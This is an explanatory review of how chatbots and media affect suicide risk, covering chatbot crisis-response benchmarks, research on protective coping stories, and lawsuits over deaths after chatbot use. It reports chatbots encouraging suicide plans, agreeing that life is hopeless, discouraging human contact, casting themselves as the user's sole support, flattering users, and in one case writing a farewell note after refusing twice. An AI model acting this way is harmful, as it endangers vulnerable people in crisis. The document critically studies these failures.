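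The VERA-MH benchmark (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) comes closer to clinical practice. Its scoring guide covers whether a chatbot detects possible risk, asks at least one clear, direct question about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and is open about the limits of AI. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues applied it to 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation.

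In only 1.5% of their ratings, the clinicians reported that a chatbot had failed to detect that something was wrong. But in 53%, they reported a potentially harmful failure to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe. A test that checked only for helpline numbers and forbidden information would have missed this second failure.

The clinicians gave different ratings about a quarter of the time, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. Bentley and colleagues also had language models score the conversations, because having clinicians rate every new version of a chatbot would be too slow. The models' scores agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, but the models missed between 15% and 23% of the responses that the clinicians considered potentially harmful.

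#### Noticing danger without acting fully

In October 2026, researchers at the company Scale AI reported a similar gap in a much larger test. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations. Each conversation has its own list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance, and

score = total weight of the items the reply satisfies ÷ total weight of all items

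A reply that satisfies items weighted 20 and 10 but misses another weighted 10 scores 30/40, or 75%. The best of the 25 models tested, Muse Spark 1.2, averaged 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the lowest, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%.

The median model satisfied 94.5% of the items about avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those about de-escalation (calming the situation). Across all models, 35.3% of replies that fully recognised the crisis still missed at least one recommended step towards help. In a sample of 200 such conversations, most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. The serious failure, offering no route to human help, occurred in 5.5% of the sample.

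The scores also depend on length, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy each item. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Nobody knows whether someone in crisis would read a reply that long. Under the VERA-MH guide, a chatbot is rated lower if it gives help in an overwhelming way, so the same long reply could score well on one benchmark and less well on the other.

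#### When the user refuses help

A referral helps only if the person follows it up, and many people do not. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some avoid helplines for fear that a call could lead to involuntary hospital treatment. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused each recommendation of outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. They ran this script 150 times with each of 17 chatbots in September 2026.

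All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. In each of the five cases where the researchers tested two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

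Persistence in recommending help is only part of a good response. Gemini 3.7 Flash looks safest by that measure, but after the change of subject it asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7% of its replies. During the refusals, the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply but seldom recommended outside help. GPT-5.6 Luna was unusual in that it kept recommending help through about eight refusals and also asked about safety in 91% of its replies after the subject changed. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping the person from seeking it.

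Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be in recommending help. Repeating a phone number ten times could drive a user away, but dropping the subject after one refusal could leave them with only the chatbot to turn to. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is more worrying than stopping early. The test used the programming interface without added instructions, so the apps most people use may behave differently.

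#### Companion apps

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public versions of six products. A language model played six users, from a teenager to an elderly widow, each either having suicidal thoughts or planning to act on them. Every conversation ran for 20 turns, and another model, GPT-5.4, marked harmful behaviour such as encouraging a plan, agreeing that life was hopeless or discouraging contact with other people. The researchers tested three characters on Character.AI, where users can create their own. This table gives the share of each system's 120 conversations in which GPT-5.4 marked at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

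| System | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, but this did not prevent harmful replies. The companion apps' replies also got worse when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, while GPT-5.5's became more careful.

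Differences this large are unlikely to be an artefact of the scoring, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the published validation does not include a check of whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly to the conversations. GPT-5.4 also came from the same company as one of the systems it scored. The largest increase at the planning stage was in "substituting professional care", a definition that two of the six experts had initially rejected. A Character.AI character called "Therapist" is also almost certain to do this to some extent.

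The 2026 tests show that the leading general chatbots are now good at what the guidelines for journalists ask for, at least in their own apps. They are much less consistent at what only a conversation requires, and some companion products do badly at both. Rankings differ between tests. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour in one test, while other Claude models were the quickest to stop recommending outside help in another.

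### From test scores to injuries and deaths

All these tests measure compliance, meaning how closely a chatbot's replies follow rules that experts consider sensible. None measures whether anyone was hurt, because the users were scripts or simulations. Rein and colleagues say that their benchmark does not measure real-world harm, and they found only weak evidence that its scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. Bentley and colleagues showed that an automated judge agrees with clinicians, which makes the scores reliable, but they did not show that the replies clinicians prefer prevent deaths.

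A chatbot can follow a guideline more closely and still have worse outcomes. In an invented example, two chatbots each talk to 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts. One gives a helpline number to all 1,000, and 30 of them call. The other talks with each person first, asks what they are afraid of, and gives the number to 700, of whom 70 call. The first chatbot would score higher on a test that counts referrals, although more than twice as many people reached a human being after talking to the second. The number of calls is also an imperfect measure, since calling does not guarantee that a person will be safe.

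A test that checks only for refusals or harmful content will also pass a useless reply, even an empty one. Rein and colleagues found that one model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning a suicide.

Medicine has repeatedly relied on indirect measures that turned out to be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. The heartbeats were measured accurately, and it was plausible that suppressing them would save lives, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients taking the drugs died.

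Validating a chatbot benchmark as a stand-in for outcomes would take several kinds of evidence:

- **Real conversations.** A chatbot's score with simulated users should match how it behaves with real ones. Clinicians rated the way VERA-MH's simulated users communicated as only somewhat realistic, and real people explain, joke, change their minds and come back the next day.
- **Later outcomes.** Among similar users, those who received higher-scoring replies should later have less suicidal ideation, seek more help or harm themselves less. This needs follow-up outside the chat, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another product or died.
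- **Deliberate changes.** When a company changes its chatbot in a way that raises the score, outcomes should improve compared with a randomly chosen group who still have the old version. Several such comparisons, with different changes and products, would show whether a bigger gain in the score brings a bigger gain in safety.

A trial would need a large but achievable number of participants. Suppose that 5% of users who disclose suicidal thoughts go to hospital for self-harm over the next few months, and that a better way of responding would cut this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 6,700 people in each group. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT alone has far more such users every week. Following them up would be harder than finding them, because it would require consent, secure links to health records and a plan for anyone in immediate danger.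 Detecting an effect on deaths would require a far larger study.

Until such evidence exists, a low score is still a good reason to fix a product. A chatbot should not help a person plan a suicide, and no trial is needed to show that. The missing evidence matters more where the benchmarks and the clinicians disagree, such as on how long a reply should be, how often to ask questions and what to do when someone refuses help.

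## Stories of coping and the evidence that media can protect

Guidelines for journalists are mainly meant to prevent harm. Some researchers have asked whether media can also protect people by telling stories of others who got through a suicidal crisis. The evidence for this, known as the Papageno effect, comes from a study of newspapers, a set of randomised trials and research on a hit song.

### The Austrian newspaper study

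*Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, the 2010 study that named the effect, collected articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest national newspapers in the first half of 2005. The researchers discarded those that mentioned suicide only briefly, used the word as a metaphor or covered suicide bombings, leaving 497 articles. They recorded about 45 features of each article, such as whether it repeated a myth about suicide or gave contact details for a support service.

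They then looked at suicides in the area where most of the newspaper's readers lived. For each article, they took the suicide rate in the week starting on the day of publication and subtracted the rate in the week starting 14 days earlier. They skipped the week in between, in case the story had already appeared on television or online.

A statistical method that groups articles by the features they tend to share produced four classes.

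| Class of article | Typical content | Average change in weekly suicides per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide case | Short, often repeated reports of a death | +0.03 |
| Mastery of crisis | Someone who had suicidal thoughts but did not attempt suicide | −0.08 |
| Epidemiological facts | Research and statistics | +0.14 |
| Expert opinion | Prevention programmes, corrected myths, sources of help | +0.13 |

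Only the second class of articles was followed by a fall in suicides. In one article about suicidal thoughts, the singer Tom Jones recalled thinking about suicide before his first hit. In the largest area, with about 3.5 million people, a fall of 0.08 per 100,000 would mean roughly three fewer deaths in a week. But the correlation between this class and the change in suicides was only −0.11, so the class accounted for little more than 1% of the variation.

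The results for the other classes show why this is weak evidence of cause. Suicides rose after articles that quoted experts or told readers where to find help. After the researchers adjusted for the newspaper, the month and the article's other features, the estimated rise after articles with contact details for a support service (0.14) was almost as large as the estimated fall after articles about suicidal thoughts (0.15), though it was not quite statistically significant. Printing a helpline number is unlikely to have caused the rise. A likelier explanation is that newspapers quote experts and print helpline numbers when suicides are already rising, so the following week tends to have more deaths whatever the article contains. The researchers suggested instead that these articles often mixed useful information with sensational claims. The fall after coping stories could likewise have been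 caused by something other than the stories.

The study also had less information about coping than its name for the class suggests. The coders recorded whether an article focused on suicidal thoughts without an attempt, which only 26 articles did, but they did not separately record how the person coped. Articles published in the same area on the same day also share the same change in suicides, so the 497 articles provide much less evidence than 497 separate events would.

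### Trials of coping stories

A randomised trial removes the problem of timing, because participants are assigned their stories at random. *Effect of Educative Suicide Prevention News Articles Featuring Experts* (2018) recruited 545 adults online and gave each person one of three articles. The first was an interview with a doctor who had come through a suicidal crisis. The second was an interview with a doctor who treated suicidal patients but had not had such a crisis, and the third was a doctor's advice on avoiding flu.

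In *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) obtained the individual records from this trial and seven others, with 2,350 participants in all. Six took place in Austria and two in Australia. The control groups read or watched something of similar length unrelated to suicide, such as a text about boy scouts or a documentary about the brain.

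The main analysis used the six trials with personal stories of coping and only the participants with some vulnerability to suicide. In three of the trials that meant a score for suicidal ideation in the worse half of the sample before the story, and the other three each used a different definition. Because the trials used different scales, the meta-analysis converted each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD):

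SMD = (average score after the story − average score in the control group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

In the trial with the three articles, vulnerable readers of the interview with the doctor who had been through a crisis averaged 2.81, and those who read the flu article averaged 3.02. Lower scores are better. The difference of 0.21 is a little over a quarter of the standard deviation (SMD −0.28).

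| Material | Vulnerable participants | Time of measurement | SMD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article about a man who called a crisis line | 51 | Immediately | −0.16 (−0.72 to 0.41) |
| Interview with a doctor who had been suicidal | 165 | Immediately | −0.28 (−0.58 to 0.03) |
| Video of a young woman who had been suicidal | 90 | Immediately | −0.51 (−0.94 to −0.08) |
| Article about coping with a crisis | 21 | One week | −0.42 (−1.38 to 0.53) |
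| Suicide prevention websites | 79 | One week | −0.14 (−0.67 to 0.40) |
| Three-hour television documentary | 163 | Four weeks | −0.02 (−0.33 to 0.29) |
| All six | 569 | | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04) |

All six estimates favour the coping story, though only one is statistically significant by itself. An SMD of −0.22 is small. It means the average vulnerable person who saw a coping story scored better than about 59% of the vulnerable people in the control group, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

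Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues describe a protective effect lasting up to four weeks. The table doesn't support that duration, because the only trial with a four-week follow-up found almost no difference. That trial tested *Man Up*, an Australian documentary about men who had come through crises, and was the only one of the six to use a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Of the other five, one measured how quickly people associated certain words. The other four used all or part of a scale of reasons for living, on which people rate how important certain beliefs would be as reasons not to kill themselves, such as the belief that they can cope with their problems. Someone who has just read about a person coping may rate that belief higher for an hour without being any safer the next week.

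#### Vulnerable people and everyone else

When the meta-analysis included all 1,138 participants in the six trials, the SMD shrank to −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11). Coping stories may help only people who have something to cope with. People with few suicidal thoughts also have little room to improve. But the interval for all participants includes most of the effect estimated for vulnerable participants, so the trials don't firmly show that the two groups respond differently.

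The researchers had planned to report results for people at different levels of vulnerability. After registering the study, they made the analysis of vulnerable participants the main one and the analysis of all participants a secondary check. They disclosed the change and explained, sensibly, that prevention is meant for vulnerable people. Still, if the main analysis had included all participants, the main finding would have been no clear effect.

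"Vulnerable" also covers people in very different situations. In *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler and Till randomised 266 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. The meta-analysis counted only those with an attempt in the past year as vulnerable, which left 21 people in the comparison. In another trial, the vulnerable participants were those who identified most with the article they had just read. Selecting people by their reaction to the material loses some of the benefit of randomising them, but that trial was too small to change the total much.

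Members of the review team had also run all eight original trials. Outside researchers assessed the trials for risk of bias and rated none as high risk, but a replication by an unconnected group would be more reassuring.

#### Newer formats

Later experiments tested shorter material. *Social media influencers and the Papageno effect* (Arendt, Till and colleagues, 2025) tested posts by an invented influencer who had survived a suicide attempt. Half of the participants saw ten of his posts about recovery, and the other half saw ten posts about boy scouts. Suicidal thoughts fell more after the recovery posts, especially among participants who had more of them at the start, and intentions to seek help rose.

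The analysis included only the 354 people who finished the survey, out of 1,025 who opened its first page. Many of the rest probably left before seeing any posts. But if the recovery posts upset some people so much that they quit, the results would leave out people the posts had harmed. The surveys of *13 Reasons Why* viewers had the same weakness because they excluded anyone who had stopped watching.

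Results for videos are mixed. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* found less suicidal ideation after a short film about a boy who got help, and stronger intentions to seek help four weeks later. *Digital health interventions for suicide prevention among LGBTQ*, a review, describes a trial in which videos improved intentions to seek help but not suicidal ideation overall. The estimate in the 2022 meta-analysis was too uncertain to show whether there was an effect on help-seeking.

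The trials give reasonable evidence that a coping story can slightly improve vulnerable people's answers to these questions soon afterwards. They don't show whether the improvement lasts or prevents any deaths.

### A song named after a crisis line

In April 2017, the American rapper Logic released a song called "1-800-273-8255", then the number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988). A man in the song calls the Lifeline, tells the counsellor he does not want to live, and comes through his crisis. The song reached number three in the American charts.

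In *Association of Logic's hip hop song*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used about 82,000 tweets to identify when public attention to the song was strongest. The three main periods, totalling 34 days, followed the song's release and Logic's performances at the MTV Video Music Awards and the Grammy Awards, and the researchers also examined two smaller peaks. They fitted an interrupted time series model to daily calls and suicides from 2010 until three weeks before the release.

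| Event | Days | Extra calls | Change in suicides (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the song | 3 | 618 | −33 (−77 to 11) |
| Release of the video | 5 | 301 | +37 (−24 to 98) |
| MTV awards | 28 | 10,215 | −150 (−364 to 63) |
| News about the rise in calls | 3 | 476 | +35 (−9 to 80) |
| Grammy Awards | 3 | 759 | −30 (−75 to 14) |
| The three main events together | 34 | 9,915 | −245 (−453 to −36) |

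The last row comes from a separate model, so it is not the sum of the others. Over the 34 days, the Lifeline received 6.9% more calls than expected (4.6% to 9.2%), and 5.5% fewer people died by suicide (0.8% to 10.1%).

The evidence that the song increased calls to the Lifeline is strong. Calls rose significantly after each of the three main events, and they rose most after the event that received the most sustained attention. The song's title is the Lifeline's number, so it is easy to see why the song would lead people to call.

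The evidence on suicides is much weaker. No single event shows a significant fall, and the estimates for the two smaller events point towards a rise. The association with suicides was significant for the three main events combined, but not when the researchers added the two smaller ones. They had planned the analysis of the three main events in advance, which counts in its favour, and the smaller events may have reached too few people. But the result is fragile because it depends on leaving out the eight days those smaller events covered.

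The number of extra calls gives another reason to be cautious about the estimate of 245 fewer deaths. If those calls had prevented all 245, one call in 40 would have prevented a death within about a month. Litman estimated that only three or four in a hundred high-risk people die by suicide over a couple of years, and most Lifeline callers are probably at lower risk. So either the song helped many people who never called, or the true fall was well below 245. Both are probably true. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues mention the first possibility, since the character in the video also finds love and makes peace with his family.

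Other events also overlapped with the song. Netflix had released *13 Reasons Why* four weeks before it. National Suicide Prevention Week fell during the 28 days after the MTV awards, and most of those days came within two months of a famous singer's suicide. Adjusting for all of these events raised the estimate from about 212 fewer deaths to 245. Three of the researchers disclosed that they worked for the organisation that runs the Lifeline.

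#### Criticism and a French comparison

National Elf Service's *Can hip-hop music help to prevent suicide?*, an appraisal for clinicians, warns that the people who called the Lifeline, or who did not die, may never have heard the song. The appraisal also suggests that the fall in suicides disappeared in all three of the study's extra checks, but it disappeared only in the one that combined all five events. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Association of the Song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline Calls and Suicides* calls the study well designed but says it does not establish causality.

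The closest study to a replication comes from France. On 9 January 2022, the Belgian singer Stromae performed "L'enfer", a song about his own suicidal thoughts, live on television. In *The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae's song L'enfer*, Notredame, Saint-Dizier and colleagues (2025) found no increase in calls to the French helpline. They also examined hospital admissions for suicide attempts, and concluded that celebrities' accounts of suicidal thoughts should come with prevention messages to reduce the risk of contagion.

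This doesn't refute the American study, because the two songs differ in ways that should matter. In Logic's song, listeners learn whom to call and hear the call help, while Stromae's song describes what suicidal thoughts are like. Few people on Twitter mentioned the helpline after Stromae's performance. This suggests that openness about suicidal thoughts may not be enough to make people seek help.

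There are few other population studies. The 2022 meta-analysis mentions four, including the original Austrian one, that compared stories about suicidal thoughts with later suicides. Three found fewer suicides after such stories, and one found no association.

### Randomise people or count deaths

The trials and the song study have opposite weaknesses. The trials randomly assign who sees the story, so a difference between large groups is unlikely to have another cause, but they measure outcomes by questionnaire, usually within a week. The song study counted deaths across a whole country, but exposure to the song wasn't randomised, so the fall in deaths may have had another cause.

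Researchers can't easily fix this by running a trial that counts deaths. If the song did reduce suicides by 5.5% for 34 days, a trial in the general population would need about 370 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial that followed high-risk people for two years would still need about 140,000 in each group, assuming 3.5% of them would die by suicide in that time. Actual trials are far smaller. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a review, found only one study that reported suicide deaths, and nobody in either of its groups died during the year of follow-up.

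The two kinds of study are therefore most useful together. If coping stories reduce suicidal ideation in trials, a fall in deaths after a popular coping story is less likely to be a coincidence. Such a fall would also make it less likely that the change in questionnaire scores is trivial. The two kinds of study also have different sources of error. A celebrity's death or an unusual spring could distort the national figures, while participants who tell researchers what they want to hear could distort the trial results.

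The studies agree, but none shows that the people whose suicidal thoughts eased were the ones who would otherwise have died. Researchers could randomise places instead of people, for instance by advertising a coping story in some cities and not others, and then compare hospital visits for self-harm. Those visits are common enough to study and matter more than a questionnaire score.

### Why counting harm alone is not enough

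The same medium can harm or help people. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015), a laboratory experiment, found that suicidal tendencies rose in more vulnerable viewers after a film that ended in suicide, particularly if they identified with the character who died. A film about someone overcoming a crisis appeared to help viewers who were more vulnerable.

A study that records only harm will miss any protective effect. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people read a coping story and 1,000 read something unrelated, and a week later the researchers ask both groups whether their suicidal thoughts have changed.

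| | Worse | Unchanged | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping story | 60 | 700 | 240 |
| Unrelated article | 50 | 800 | 150 |

Researchers who counted only the people who got worse would miss the 90 more who improved. They would report a relative risk of 1.2 and might advise newspapers to stop printing such stories. Subtracting ten from 90 would not be enough either, because a few people may have become much worse while many became slightly better.

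The 2022 meta-analysis concludes that coping stories are unlikely to harm vulnerable people, but its main result is an average, which could improve even if a minority got worse. To check for that, researchers would need to report how many people in each trial group got worse.

Counting all suicides in a population measures the net effect of the coverage studied, even when the researchers expected harm. But researchers have mostly studied the stories they thought most dangerous, so their results can't show whether the media as a whole raise or lower the number of suicides.

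Collections of individual deaths are even more one-sided, because they can include people whom a story or a chatbot harmed but not people whom it saved.

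## Deaths after chatbot conversations

Collections of individual deaths are one-sided, but they often include a record of what the person read, which studies of newspapers and television never had. Phillips could not tell whether anyone who died in August 1962 had read about Marilyn Monroe's death. When someone dies after months of chatbot use, relatives can often read everything the person wrote and every reply. Families have based lawsuits on these logs. Anyone who finds these accounts distressing can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, or search for a local crisis line.

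### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people who loved him and advised him on how to end his life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes *Raine v. OpenAI* as the first suit of its kind against the company. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the parents' lawyers intend to prove that OpenAI rushed the product to market.

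OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In its formal answer to his family's complaint, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also says the family quoted the chats selectively, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

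Both sides rely on counts that are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the parents' complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as their son did. But a chatbot that asks about suicidal thoughts and keeps naming a suicide helpline will also use the word often. OpenAI's 100 referrals don't show that the conversations were safe, because a conversation can contain 100 good replies and a few very dangerous ones. The important evidence is what ChatGPT wrote when he was deciding what to do, and the public has seen only the extracts that each side chose.

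### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the app drew him into an intense emotional and sexualised relationship with one character and that he withdrew from ordinary life. She also alleged that the company had released the product to children without adequate safeguards. According to her complaint, he exchanged messages with the character moments before he died.

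The company asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing it to earlier suits over music, films, television and video games, which courts had dismissed because the alleged harm came from protected speech (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). It also argued that product liability law does not cover services or ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let the product liability claims continue as far as they concerned the app's design.

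That ruling did not establish cause, because a judge deciding such a motion assumes that the family's allegations are true. In January 2026, CNN reported that Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, had agreed to settle her case and others. No jury will hear the evidence about why her son died, and agreeing to settle is not an admission of fault.

A federal judge in California dismissed a similar suit against Netflix in January 2022. The family of a 15-year-old girl who died in April 2017 had argued that Netflix's recommendation system steered vulnerable children towards *13 Reasons Why* without a proper warning. The judge reasoned that the claims depended on the content of the series, which was protected expression. Both families attributed the harm to product design, but that is easier to argue about a system that writes a new reply to each user than about a finished drama.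 The girl's family also had no record of how she had responded to what she watched.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died in February 2025 at age 29, NPR reported. Nobody close to her knew about her conversations with ChatGPT until her best friend asked to see her laptop months later. Most of the nearly 1,800-page log is about ordinary things such as recipes, job applications and names for a puppy, but she had also instructed ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry.

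When Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT recommended professional help, a safety plan and the 988 helpline. But it also gave advice about medication, and it agreed to write a note to her parents after refusing twice. Her mother, Laura Reiley, is mainly concerned that ChatGPT replaced conversations with other people. She believes that without it, more of her daughter's distress would have reached her friends, parents or therapist, and that her daughter might be alive. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, found that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist.

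Reiley's explanation is plausible, but the log can't confirm it because it doesn't show whom, if anyone, Rottenberg would otherwise have told. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let anyone know, directly or indirectly, that they were thinking about it. Rottenberg might have told nobody even without the chatbot. Finding out whether confiding in a chatbot makes people less likely to confide in a person would take studies of many users.

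Several of ChatGPT's replies would have scored well on a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot recognizes danger and refers the user to help. If Reiley is right, those replies could also have made it easier to keep the secret.

Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, so a count of lawsuits would leave their daughter out.

### The lawsuits that followed

Other families did sue, and a California court has brought many of the cases against OpenAI together in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion behind that decision. Five of the eight cases it discusses concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected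 at least 50.

The litigation could take years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the lawyers who would lead it (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The claims mostly use established legal theories. In *Raine*, for example, the parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

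Eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI in October, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety about harmful products. A state can usually win a case about deceptive claims without proving that the product caused any particular death, so the outcomes of these suits may be weak evidence about whether chatbots contribute to suicide.

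### What the news coverage contains

Most people know about these deaths from the news. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases in which someone's mental health worsened after chatbot use. Two coders recorded how each article described the case. They could not code every feature for every article, so the totals differ from feature to feature.

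| Feature | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a death by suicide | 35 of 61 | 57% |
| Relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 | 56% |
| Relied mainly on police or medical records | 1 of 61 | 2% |
| Described the causal link as "alleged" | 33 of 61 | 54% |
| Stated that the chatbot "contributed to" the harm | 14 of 61 | 23% |
| Stated that the chatbot "caused" the harm | 5 of 61 | 8% |
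| Mentioned another possible explanation | 4 of 71 | 6% |
| Included crisis resources | 18 of 71 | 25% |

These are percentages of articles, so a death covered in ten articles counts ten times, and the 57% figure is not the share of people harmed by chatbots who died. The search went back to November 2022, but every article it found appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, probably because the reviewers looked only at the first 100 Google News results for each search. It therefore missed the first reports of the *Garcia* and *Raine* suits.

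The wording was more careful than the reviewers had expected, although "alleged" may just reflect how journalists write about lawsuits. The near absence of medical and police records matters more. More than half of the articles gave no information about whether the person had a history of mental illness, and very few mentioned any other explanation. Readers would learn far more about the chatbot than about the rest of the person's life, which makes the chatbot look like the whole explanation.

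#### Could the coverage be contagious?

Reporting on these deaths could itself raise the risk of suicide. Chung and colleagues classed 41% of the headlines as alarmist, and three-quarters of the articles left out crisis resources. Stories based on chat logs may also include details that guidelines advise journalists to omit, such as the person's last messages or what they learned about methods. Many of the stories are about teenagers, and young readers may identify with those who died.

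Nobody appears to have tested whether suicides rise after news coverage of deaths that followed chatbot conversations. The people who died were not celebrities, and the evidence that coverage of non-celebrity deaths leads to more suicides is mixed. Still, the heavy New York coverage of 1913 and 1914 is a reason not to dismiss the possibility.

If news coverage of these deaths leads to further suicides, its effect will be easy to mistake for one caused by chatbots. For example, if several teenagers who used ChatGPT died by suicide after a widely reported lawsuit, either the chatbot or the news story could have contributed. Publicity also makes families and coroners more likely to check a phone for chatbot logs, so the number of known cases could rise even if the number of deaths did not.

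### Reports from people who believe a chatbot harmed them

Relatives and users have also reported harm directly to the Human Line Project, a support group that collected accounts through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from users and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners.

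Clinicians who read the reports judged that 102 described delusional beliefs. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 11 reports and death by suicide in four. This suggests that news coverage, which is mostly about suicide, gives a misleading picture of the harms people report. But the form had no standard question about suicidal thoughts, so the count of 11 is probably too low.

All four deaths were necessarily reported second-hand, and the form for second-hand reports had no question about earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Only 9% of second-hand accounts mentioned one, compared with 55% of first-hand accounts. The information needed to judge other explanations is therefore most likely to be missing in the cases with the greatest harm.

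Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, which may help explain the timing. But chatbot use was also growing quickly, and a form that opened in August would tend to attract reports of recent harm. Morrin and colleagues say their data can't establish how common these harms are or what caused them. The reports are more useful for deciding what to study, just as doctors' reports of suspected side effects can prompt studies of a drug.

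### Counting incidents against use

A rising number of incidents may mean that chatbots are getting more dangerous, that more people are using them or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose separating the first two by estimating harm and exposure separately:

harm per exposure = number of harmful events ÷ number of opportunities for harm

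They applied this to American users' conversations about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counted as harmful if the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the share that were harmful nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that conversations have become safer while use has grown. Using rough estimates of the uncertainty, they give this classification a 59% probability.

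The distinction is valuable, but these numbers are weak. No source records how many such conversations were harmful, so the researchers used OpenAI's published test results. From these they inferred that 60% of ChatGPT's responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then applied those rates to every company's chatbots. The fall in the harmful share is therefore an assumption built into the calculation, and the only evidence for it is OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI's tests also used "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably far too high for conversations in general. The rates also measure undesirable replies rather than injuries to users.

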